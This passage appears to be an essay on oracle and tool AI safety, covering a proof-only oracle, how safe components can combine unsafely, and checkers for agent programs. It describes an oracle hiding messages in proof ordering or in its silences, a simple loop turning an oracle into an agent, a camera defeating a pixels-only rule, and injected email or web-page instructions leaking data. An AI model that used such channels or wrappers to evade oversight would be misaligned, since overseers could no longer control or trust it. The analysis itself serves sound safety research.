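Designers can also restrict what a model may say without changing its training. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents an imaginary conversation that leads to an extreme version of this approach. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, because it sounds safe. Bob replies that its safety is limited by how well its makers can give it a stable goal of only answering questions, and that this goal is difficult to formalize. Alice thinks it must still be safer than the alternatives, and Bob asks how much safer.

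The resulting oracle may output only proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. People write down a statement, the oracle looks for a proof, and a simple program checks the proof and discards it if it contains a mistake.

The check works because verifying an answer can be much easier than finding one. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. But if somebody suggests 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, no matter who suggested them or why.

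A formal proof is a list of lines. Each line must either be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One rule allows anybody who has written "P" and "if P, then Q" to write "Q". With two such axioms, a short proof of R looks like this:

1. P (axiom)
2. If P, then Q (axiom)
3. Q (from lines 1 and 2)
4. If Q, then R (axiom)
5. R (from lines 3 and 4)

To check line 5, the program confirms that lines 3 and 4 have the form the rule requires. It needs no information about what the letters mean or how the oracle found the proof. If the oracle leaves out line 4, line 5 fails and the program rejects the whole proof. If the axioms are true and the rule never leads from true statements to a false one, then line 3 must be true, and so must line 5. The same reasoning works for a proof with a million lines. Even an oracle trained to deceive could not get a proof of a false statement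 past the program.

People still have to trust the axioms, the checker and the computer it runs on, and to be sure that the statement expresses what they meant. But the checker can be short enough for experts to read in full, which is impossible with a large neural network. Checking a proof also doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The judges of the SmartVault had to compare each answer with their own beliefs, which allowed the human simulator to pass.

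The proof could still carry a message. If ten of its lines can go in any order, the oracle can choose among 3,628,800 arrangements, enough to encode about 22 bits, or a very short word. To prevent this, a designer could destroy the proof and display only the word "proved". The oracle could then choose only whether to find a proof. If people ask about 20 provable statements, it can send at most 20 bits by answering some and staying silent on others. People should therefore never treat silence as evidence that a statement is false.

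This is probably the most exact scope anyone has proposed for a powerful oracle, and it excludes most of what people want to know. The oracle could prove that A–C–B is the quickest route on the driver's map, since no other route takes less than 9 minutes, but not that the road from C to B is open this morning. It could prove that a drug's estimated benefit follows from the numbers in a clinical trial, but not that the hospital recorded the numbers correctly. It could not advise anyone on whether to ask the chair for a favor. It might prove that a computer program meets its specification, which could be very valuable, but somebody would have to write the specification. Choosing what to prove would then raise Yudkowsky's difficulty again.

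Some mathematical answers are also out of reach. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson describes a 7,918-state Turing machine that he and Adam Yedidia published. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that follows a table of rules. If a certain stronger theory is consistent, this machine runs forever, but nobody can prove that from the axioms of ZF, even with another standard axiom added. If people asked the oracle whether the machine runs forever, it could never give the true answer, which is yes.

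Within mathematics, however, such a narrow channel can convey a great deal. Lean, a language for writing formal proofs with a program that checks them, uses different foundations from ZF but works on the same principle. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by an unreleased model, each of which settled or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. According to Quartz (2026), the release included Lean proofs of all ten, with no uses of "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the price of one of its existing models.

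Specialists still need to read proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, which takes time. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A proof checker can go through hundreds of formal proofs without a specialist, so the limit on answers would hinder mathematicians much less than doctors or drivers.

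The model behind the ten results was not a proof oracle, since it also wrote in English. It found the arguments and then translated them into Lean itself. A reader of such a release has to check that each formal statement means the same as the English one. The checker would accept a proof that every whole number both greater than 10 and less than 5 has some remarkable property, because there are no such numbers. The definitions behind an actual theorem could contain a similar mistake that is harder to notice. With the ZF oracle, people write the statement before the search begins, so only they can make this mistake.

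### When the question is too hard

An oracle that searches for proofs can use almost any amount of computing power. If a proof has 20 steps, with ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ candidates, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Real provers search far more efficiently, but people can always ask a harder question, and more computers would often help.

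This was the point of Tallinn's test in his emails with Karnofsky, which required designers to name a mechanism that would keep a hard search from having harmful side effects. He suggested asking the oracle whether a program ever stops, or whether P equals NP, an open problem about whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. He assumed that the oracle would prefer a future in which the question has an answer, would contain powerful components working toward that future, and might know more physics than its designers.

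Karnofsky replied the next day that this sounded reasonable "for one who is worried that their Oracle is unsafe". He named no mechanism in that remark, but the same email contained his short program, which had fixed data and actions. He later defended the program's prediction function as just a calculation.

Tallinn had also suggested that a safe system would need limited contact with its surroundings, and that the system and each of its parts should look for results that are good enough rather than the best possible. He thought both requirements would be difficult to meet, partly because a program that maximizes something is simpler to write. Karnofsky answered that people from the Singularity Institute had often made this argument to him, but that it had made sense to him only for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data.

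The two kinds of goal lead to different behavior when a question is hard. An oracle that only needs a valid proof can stop as soon as it finds one, but an oracle that maximizes the probability that its answer is true can always do more to raise that probability. If it is 99% sure, it can check again and reach 99.9%, and more computers would let it check once more. Tallinn had this kind of implicit goal in mind.

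A designer can also stop the search from outside. Suppose the oracle runs on one computer with no network connection, and a separate timer cuts the power after an hour. If the oracle has found no proof by then, the user gets no answer. Tallinn asked for this sort of mechanism, which works without anyone knowing the oracle's goals. If a user asked about Aaronson and Yedidia's machine, the oracle would stop after an hour, although the search could have gone on forever. The weak point is Tallinn's third assumption. A system with more knowledge of physics than its designers might affect the world through the computer in some way they had not considered, and no list of known connections can rule this out.

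The limit on actions is therefore more reliable than the limit on questions. To stay on one subject, a language model must recognize which questions are about that subject, and the experiments show that models easily get this wrong. A missing network cable restricts a model in the same way whatever it has learned. But this protection lasts only as long as the designers keep the data and the actions fixed.

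Developers will often have reasons to give a model tools or extra text. A model that can search the web or run programs is more useful than one that can't, and supplying text can be a sensible way to control what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter sensitive knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. But the company would then have to decide who can reach the database, and a model with access to the open web might find the same information there.

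An oracle can only answer questions, so a model that can also send messages or run programs on other computers is no longer an oracle. Any harm it did with those tools would be evidence about the risk of relaxing the limit on actions, not about oracles.

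## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

A designer can build a composed system without a network cable but still has to connect its components to one another. Vaniver's plan and Drexler's larger version of it both rely on the inference that the system is safe because each component is safe. Whether that inference is valid depends on what "safe" means.

Suppose a component is safe if it can display text on one screen and do nothing else outside the system. A system of such components acts only through them, so it too can only display text on that screen and is safe in the same sense.

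Suppose a drug is "safe" if it does not harm a patient who takes it alone. Drug A and a blood thinner can each pass this test and still cause bleeding in a patient who takes both. More tests of either drug alone would not reveal the problem, because only the combination causes the harm.

### Connecting two secure machines

Computer security researchers have dealt with this problem since the 1980s, when governments wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. Such a machine should satisfy noninterference, meaning its secret inputs don't affect what people without clearance can see. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that two machines that each have this property can form a system that lacks it when they are connected.

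Suppose two machines handle secret messages. At five o'clock, each one publicly announces whether the number of secret messages it sent and received that day was odd or even. Each machine also sends a random number of dummy messages, so odd and even are equally likely whatever it received. An outsider who hears one machine's announcement learns nothing about the messages it received.

An engineer now connects the machines so that each sends all its messages to the other. The first machine also receives messages from outside, but the second does not. Suppose they exchange seven messages and one more arrives from outside. The first machine counts eight and announces "even", while the second counts seven and announces "odd". Every message between them appears in both counts, so the announcements can differ only if an odd number came from outside. The outsider therefore knows that at least one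 secret message arrived, although both machines worked as designed.

The leak requires messages to pass in both directions. If the second machine sent its dummy messages somewhere else, they would appear only in its own count and would hide the difference again. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, that is, when no component's output can return to it through the others. They also found a way to connect machines with feedback while preserving the property.

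*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why a well-known general principle for combining guarantees does not apply to secrecy. The principle covers guarantees that an inspector could check from the record of a single run, such as "the machine never displays a forbidden drug", whereas secrecy depends on the whole set of possible runs. Suppose a machine takes in a secret bit and then displays a public bit, and all four combinations of 0 and 1 can occur. An outsider who sees a 1 learns nothing about the secret bit. If an engineer removes the two combinations in which the bits differ, the public bit always reveals the secret one, even though every remaining run was possible before.

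Some stricter properties do carry over from the parts to the whole. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described one called restrictiveness. If each machine in a connected collection has it, the whole collection has it too. But McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of “possibilistic” properties*, wrote that the security community had struggled with the general problem ever since McCullough's first work in 1987.

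In cryptography, *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2000) gives a definition of security designed to hold when a protocol is combined with others. The definition compares the protocol with an ideal version of the same task, in which a perfectly trustworthy person does the work. The protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the ideal version, whatever else is running at the same time. Designers can then use the protocol in place of the trusted person inside any larger system.

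A sealed-bid auction shows why other activity matters. Suppose bidders encrypt their bids and reveal their keys at the end. Nobody can read a bid early, so the encryption looks secure. But a rival can submit a copy of another bidder's encrypted bid, wait for her to reveal her key, and then reveal the same key. He ties with her without having known what she bid. In the ideal version, the bidders whisper their bids to a trusted auctioneer, so there is nothing to copy. The attack has no counterpart there, so the protocol fails the definition. A later tutorial by Canetti describes the limits of a more basic definition when protocols run alongside one another, and presents a stronger one that avoids them.

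This method works for auctions because a few lines can describe an honest auctioneer's job, which is to take the bids, keep them private, and announce the highest. To apply it to an adviser, someone would have to describe ideal advice just as exactly, and the criterion for good advice has proved the hardest part of the scope to write down.

### Selecting for persuasion

Suppose a company wants customers to renew their contracts and builds a system from three narrow tools. The first drafts messages and was trained only to write clear English. The second predicts the chance that a reader will agree to the request in a message. The third picks the highest number on a list.

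If the chances are spread evenly from 20% to 60%, a draft picked at random persuades 40% of readers on average. The best of n drafts persuades, on average,

20% + 40% × n / (n + 1)

This comes to about 56% for 10 drafts and almost 60% for 1,000.

The system as a whole searches for messages that persuade readers, even though none of its tools aims to persuade anyone. The first tool doesn't score its drafts, the second only makes forecasts, and the third would treat any other numbers the same way. The system is Karnofsky's loop with messages in place of actions, so it scores the messages, which Karnofsky had left unscored.

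The system also resembles the machine with two bits. It changes which drafts get through, but the drafting tool might have written any one of those drafts anyway, so nobody could find the fault by reading a single message.

With this even spread, no draft can persuade more than 60% of readers, which limits the harm. Suppose instead that one draft in 1,000 includes a false claim, such as a warning that the customer will lose her savings unless she renews, and that this persuades 90% of readers. A tester who reads 100 drafts has a 90% chance of finding no such claim. But a batch of 1,000 drafts contains at least one about 63% of the time, and the third tool then always picks it, so about 63% of the messages that customers receive include a false claim.

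An editor worried about manipulation could use the same forecasts to throw out every draft that scores above 50%. The drafting and forecasting tools would be unchanged, but the system would now reject the most persuasive messages. A safety review therefore has to cover who receives each component's output and what they do with it. People who intend harm can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and give each piece to a different model.

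### Advice that everybody follows

Many copies of one tool also form a larger system. Vaniver himself gave the example of a narrow AI that uses employment statistics and models of economics and psychology to advise schoolchildren on what to study and which careers to pursue. Advising one person this way didn't seem very dangerous to him, but he was less sure about advising everyone.

If the tool tells one student that she has a 90% chance of finding a post as a doctor, she can probably rely on that. But if it tells 20,000 students the same thing and there are only 5,000 posts, at most a quarter of them can get one. The tool then has to choose which students to steer toward medicine. No student asked it to make that choice, and a criterion based on each student's own prospects isn't enough to make it.

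Another commenter, replying to Vaniver, imagined that the tool also adds up all its advice and passes the total to a separate program that models the economy. The tool then takes in that program's forecasts as new data, treating the program as a black box. This is the same kind of feedback that caused trouble for the two machines. The commenter joked that one set of forecasts might lead the tool to recommend five years and two months in food service, a thirty-million-dollar life insurance policy and a bunker in southern Arizona.

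Even the route planner has this weakness. Gwern points out that many drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and that planners such as Google Maps and Waze can make driving in an area much worse through an effect called Braess's paradox.

Suppose 4,000 drivers go from A to B every morning. The roads from A to C and from D to B are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The roads from C to B and from A to D are wide and always take 45 minutes. Half the drivers go through C and half through D, so everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A short lane from C to D takes almost no time, but hardly anyone has heard of it.

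The planner recommends A–C–D–B to one driver, which cuts her journey to about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. When it recommends the same route to all 4,000 drivers, they all use both narrow roads, and every journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by ignoring the planner, because either of the old routes would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

Each answer is correct, but every driver's journey takes 15 minutes longer. To restore the old journey times, the planner would have to leave the lane out of its answers or ask drivers to avoid it for the sake of others. It would then need a criterion for weighing one driver's time against another's, which a planner serving a single driver does not need.

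### Tallinn's master loop

An oracle's guarantee is that it only answers questions. In the emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn described how little somebody would have to add to get around it. His "master" program amounts to this:

```
repeat:
    packet = ask_oracle("What should I send next to reach the goal?")
    send(packet)
```

Tallinn's example of a goal was to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere by sending packets of data over the internet. The loop has no intelligence and could achieve nothing alone, and the oracle never sends anything, but together they form an agent. The loop could also ask the oracle for improvements to the oracle's own code and install each one, which would start the runaway self-improvement that Tallinn feared most. He called the oracle inherently unstable because somebody might connect such a program to it, deliberately or through a bug.

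Karnofsky partly agreed, but he thought a loop that only sends packets might achieve less than a healthy, well-funded person could. Still, he thought a smarter machine would probably work out how to overpower people, as people had worked out how to kill elephants. He had also written that connecting Google Maps to a car as its "master" was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. Companies that run self-driving taxis have since done it.

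His reservation was about how much the combination could do. It doesn't show that safe parts make a safe whole, because the oracle's guarantee never covered the loop. If a person takes the loop's place and carries out every answer without reading it, the system is mainly a slower version of Tallinn's.

### Whether people would leave the loop out

Tallinn also asked about a world with several competing systems of this kind. He expected the groups running them to face enormous pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but didn't think it very relevant, because the first reckless owner would probably win before a competition developed.

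Gwern's case that agents will displace tools begins with the same waiting time. Suppose a trading firm's program takes 5 seconds to reach a decision and a person takes another 5 to approve it. Speeding up the program can at most double the firm's speed, because approval still takes 5 seconds. As the program gets faster, removing the person gives a larger speedup. Once the program needs only half a second, for example, removing the person cuts the total from 5.5 seconds to 0.5, which makes the firm 11 times as fast.

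People working with an AI may also stop adding anything to its work. In advanced chess, players consult computers during the game. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Players later left most of the play to the computer and helped by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

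He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. His short proof is that an agent can always choose only to answer questions, so the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool. He notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. Even then, the two could be equally intelligent. The proof also concerns only performance. It gives no reason to think an agent is as safe as a tool, since an agent can also choose to do more than answer questions.

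Gwern's main argument that agents do better is that they can choose what to compute and what to learn next. Suppose a drug is toxic from some dose upward, that threshold could be any of 1,000 doses, and each test shows whether one dose is toxic. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and find the threshold in 10 tests, while one that had to choose all its tests in advance would need almost 1,000.

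But a tool could recommend those 10 tests one at a time and let a person run them, as Karnofsky had suggested for data collection. It would learn just as much, but more slowly. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside a program, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and an oracle can make those without acting on the world. His argument from speed therefore seems stronger than his argument from intelligence, except where a system has to make choices about actions in the world faster than anyone can approve them.

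Steve Byrnes replied in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) that this pressure was a reason to stop at oracles. He expected any safe design to be weaker than some unsafe one, so people would eventually have to agree on a limit. An oracle could provide many of the benefits of AGI and advise on building better oracles or a safe agent. He proposed the rule "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." Outside auditors would have some chance of checking compliance, whereas a rule limiting an agent's impact would be complicated and blurry.

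Byrnes assumed that somebody had already built an oracle that gave honest, non-manipulative answers. He didn't claim that the rule would be easy to enforce, and he would have exempted narrow robots, though he wasn't sure where to draw the line. In 2022 he added a note to the post warning that it contained errors and was "certainly not reflective of my current thinking".

Several commenters doubted that the distinction was so clear. One expected companies to insist that each upgraded system was still narrow, and warned that keeping a person in the loop might make little practical difference. Another pointed out that an oracle also changes voltages, the electromagnetic field around the monitor and the reader's brain.

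The master loop shows that the rule must also cover everything that reads the screen. Somebody could point a camera at the screen and have a second program carry out whatever appears there. An auditor who inspected only the AGI would find nothing wrong, because it would still only be producing pixels. Byrnes hoped that turning an oracle into an unrestricted agent would be technically harder than removing the restraints from a limited agent, although he doubted that the barrier would be high. Tallinn's few lines of code suggest that it would be very low. Even so, auditors would find it easier to look for cameras and cables than to measure an agent's effect on the world.

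### Checking a program before it runs

If people are going to use agents anyway, designers can try to guarantee what the whole system does. Cryptographers have begun to adapt their methods to this task. They start with a predicate, a rule that classifies every combination of request, background information and answer as acceptable or unacceptable. They call a system p-complete if its answers are acceptable with probability at least p when nobody interferes. They measure its security by how much an attacker with specified powers can raise the failure rate. These powers might include inspecting the model, adding training data or planting instructions in text that the model will read.

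Their design has two parts. A "creative" system proposes a helpful answer, and a "boring" system reads the request and the proposal and either accepts or rejects it. If it rejects the proposal, the user gets an empty answer. They prove that the pair is complete and secure if both parts are, mostly by adding up the ways it can fail. If the creative system fails 1% of the time and the boring one 2%, the pair fails at most 3% of the time:

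p ≥ 0.99 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.97

This guarantee holds even if the two systems tend to fail together, so it doesn't need the assumption of independence that weakens many such calculations. But it is useful only for very reliable parts. If two systems each succeed 60% of the time, it guarantees only that both succeed at least 20% of the time.

The sum also seems to leave out the case where the creative system proposes something helpful that breaks a rule and the boring system correctly rejects it. Both systems have done their jobs, but the user gets an empty answer. If half of the helpful proposals break a rule, this happens half the time, although the formula guarantees 100% when both parts are perfect. The theorem therefore holds only if the predicate accepts an empty answer in such cases, and it then guarantees less help than it appears to.

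Within those limits, safe parts do make a safe whole, because every answer has to pass the boring system before it goes out. But the predicate is applied to one answer at a time. It could reject the false warning about a customer's savings. Each of the 4,000 sets of directions is correct, though, so there would be no reason to reject any of them, even though together they slow everyone down.

For agents, the creative system writes a program, and the boring system must prove that running it will obey written rules, much as a checker verifies the proof oracle's proofs. Suppose a user asks for a summary of her unread emails. The program fetches them, passes the text to a language model and displays the result. The boring system can confirm that the program contains no command to send anything. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward her messages to a stranger, the language model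 may be fooled, but the program gives it no way to send them. This check does not ensure that the summary is correct.

The creative system has to cooperate by writing clear, well-documented code, because no method can prove such things about every program. Other cryptographic work shows that a hostile system could hide harmful messages in its output without any efficient filter detecting them.

Checking the whole program can also catch leaks that checking each action separately would miss. Conseca, an experimental permission system for agents, writes a policy for each task and tests every proposed action against it, but does not test sequences of actions. An agent misled by a malicious web page might copy a confidential figure into a draft and then save the draft in a shared folder. Each action could pass the test, even though together they reveal the figure.

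FIDES, another experimental system, attaches labels such as "confidential" and "untrusted" to data, and the labels follow the data through every component. Whatever the agent derives from the confidential figure is also labeled confidential, so a rule can stop the agent at the second step. This guarantee suits systems made of several parts because it covers what passes between them. However, the agent sometimes has to find another plan or give up, and it is unclear how often.

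None of these methods supplies the predicate itself. The cryptographers who proposed the creative and boring systems acknowledge that no algorithm defines what makes an answer correct or useful. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant what her next meeting is, and the assistant replies that it is the one after her current meeting. The answer is true and breaks no rule, but it is no use to her.
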